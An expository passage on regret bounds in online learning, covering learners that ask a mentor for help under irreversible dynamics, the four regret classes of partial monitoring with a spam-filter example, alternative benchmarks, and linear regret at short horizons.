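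*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. It proves that a learner can have sublinear regret while asking a sublinear number of questions in processes with infinitely many states, irreversible moves and no resets. The learner never sees the payoffs, so its behaviour does not depend on them. The safety guarantee therefore holds for every admissible payoff function at once, including those that describe the chances of moving to particular states.

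The regret relative to the mentor, rather than the best policy, is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is T^(3/4) for n = 1. If the mentor never goes through a good door, a learner that also stays has zero regret relative to the mentor but 0.5T by the usual measure. Kosoy's learner can do better than its advisor, but only if the advisor sometimes takes the optimal action.

### Feedback that says too little

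Regret can be linear even when every mistake is reversible. Earlier sections described learners whose regret is linear because they choose greedily, explore too little, or have a posterior error that never shrinks. In other problems, every learner has linear regret, sometimes because the feedback is uninformative.

In partial monitoring, the learner sees a signal instead of its reward. In each round, an opponent picks an outcome and the learner picks an action, and both the reward and the signal depend on the pair. If the numbers of actions and outcomes are finite, the minimax regret grows in one of only four ways. Lattimore (2022) states this classification, which Bartók and colleagues completed in 2014, in *Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring*.

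| Growth | Example | Order at T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One action pays at least as much as the others whatever the outcome | 0 |
| √T | Coins, where the learner sees the result of its own toss | 100 |
| T^(2/3) | Filtering spam without seeing the right answer, unless the learner pays for it | 464 |
| T | Guessing a hidden coin without ever learning the result | 10,000 |

In the spam example, the learner labels each message as spam or not. It earns 1 if the label is right, but it never learns whether it was. It can also ask a person for the true label, but then it earns 0 for that message. Suppose a message is spam with probability 1/2 + Δ or 1/2 − Δ. The learner needs about 1/Δ² true labels to find out which, and it loses about 1/2 for each one. If it does not find out, it loses order ΔT. The two losses are about equal when Δ is about T^(−1/3), and both are then of order T^(2/3).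 With ordinary coins, a learner also needs about 1/Δ² observations, but it loses only about Δ for each one, because it gets them by tossing a coin that is almost as good as the best one.

Lattimore shows that a generalised information ratio determines these rates. This ratio is the expected regret in a round, raised to a power p, divided by the information gained. If p* is the smallest power that keeps the ratio bounded under every prior, the minimax regret grows like T^(1−1/p*), up to factors that grow more slowly than any positive power of T.

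- A coin learner that loses about Δ gains information of order Δ², so p* = 2 and the rate is √T.
- A spam filter that asks with probability Δ also loses about Δ, but gains information of order only Δ · Δ². This gives p* = 3 and T^(2/3).
- Guessing a hidden coin gives no information, so no power is enough and the rate is T.

If there are infinitely many possible outcomes, the four classes no longer cover every game, and for each exponent between 1/2 and 1, some game has a regret rate of T raised to that exponent.

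Whether a game counts as hopeless also depends on the benchmark. For the hidden coin, the usual regret compares the learner with someone who always makes the guess that turns out to be right more often. In 1999, Aldo Rustichini proposed comparing the learner with the best guarantee available to someone who knows only how often each signal occurs. For the hidden coin, that guarantee is being right half the time, which any learner can match by guessing at random. With this benchmark, no finite game is hopeless, and the minimax regret is at most of order T^(2/3).

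### Horizons too short to learn

Regret also grows linearly with the horizon T while the learner has tried only a small part of what it could do. For K unrelated actions, the lower bound min(√(KT), T)/20 equals T/20 when K ≥ T.

A harder example has K actions, of which one always pays 1 and the others always pay 0. The best policy is to try a new action in every round until one pays. With 100,000 actions and 10,000 rounds, this policy finds the good action in 10% of runs, about halfway through on average, so its expected reward is about 500 and its regret is about 9,500. With 10 million rounds, the regret is about 50,000, or 0.5% of the maximum reward. Regret is therefore sublinear as the horizon grows with K fixed, but for a learner with only 10,000 rounds it is still about 95% of the maximum reward.

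In an episodic process with S states, K actions and τ steps per episode, the minimax benchmark for regret over T rounds is the smaller of T and τ√(SKT), up to logarithms. The two are equal at SKτ episodes, which is 800 for 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps. With fewer episodes, the benchmark is T, so the worst-case regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

The number of possibilities grows rapidly with the number of dimensions. For rewards that vary over a d-dimensional cube with bounded slope, the optimal regret rate given earlier is T^((d+1)/(d+2)), so the average regret per round falls only as T^(−1/(d+2)). Ignoring constants, reducing this average to 0.1 takes 1,000 rounds in one dimension and 10¹² in ten.

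The choice of learner can still matter greatly at such horizons. Leike and colleagues describe a problem with n + 1 actions and n rounds. One action is known to pay 1 − ε. One of the other n pays 1 and the rest pay 0, but the learner does not know which. The Bayes-optimal policy always takes the known action and has regret εn. Thompson sampling, which never takes an action known to be suboptimal, tries the others one at a time and has regret of about n/2. For n = 100 and ε = 0.01, these regrets are 1 and about 50.
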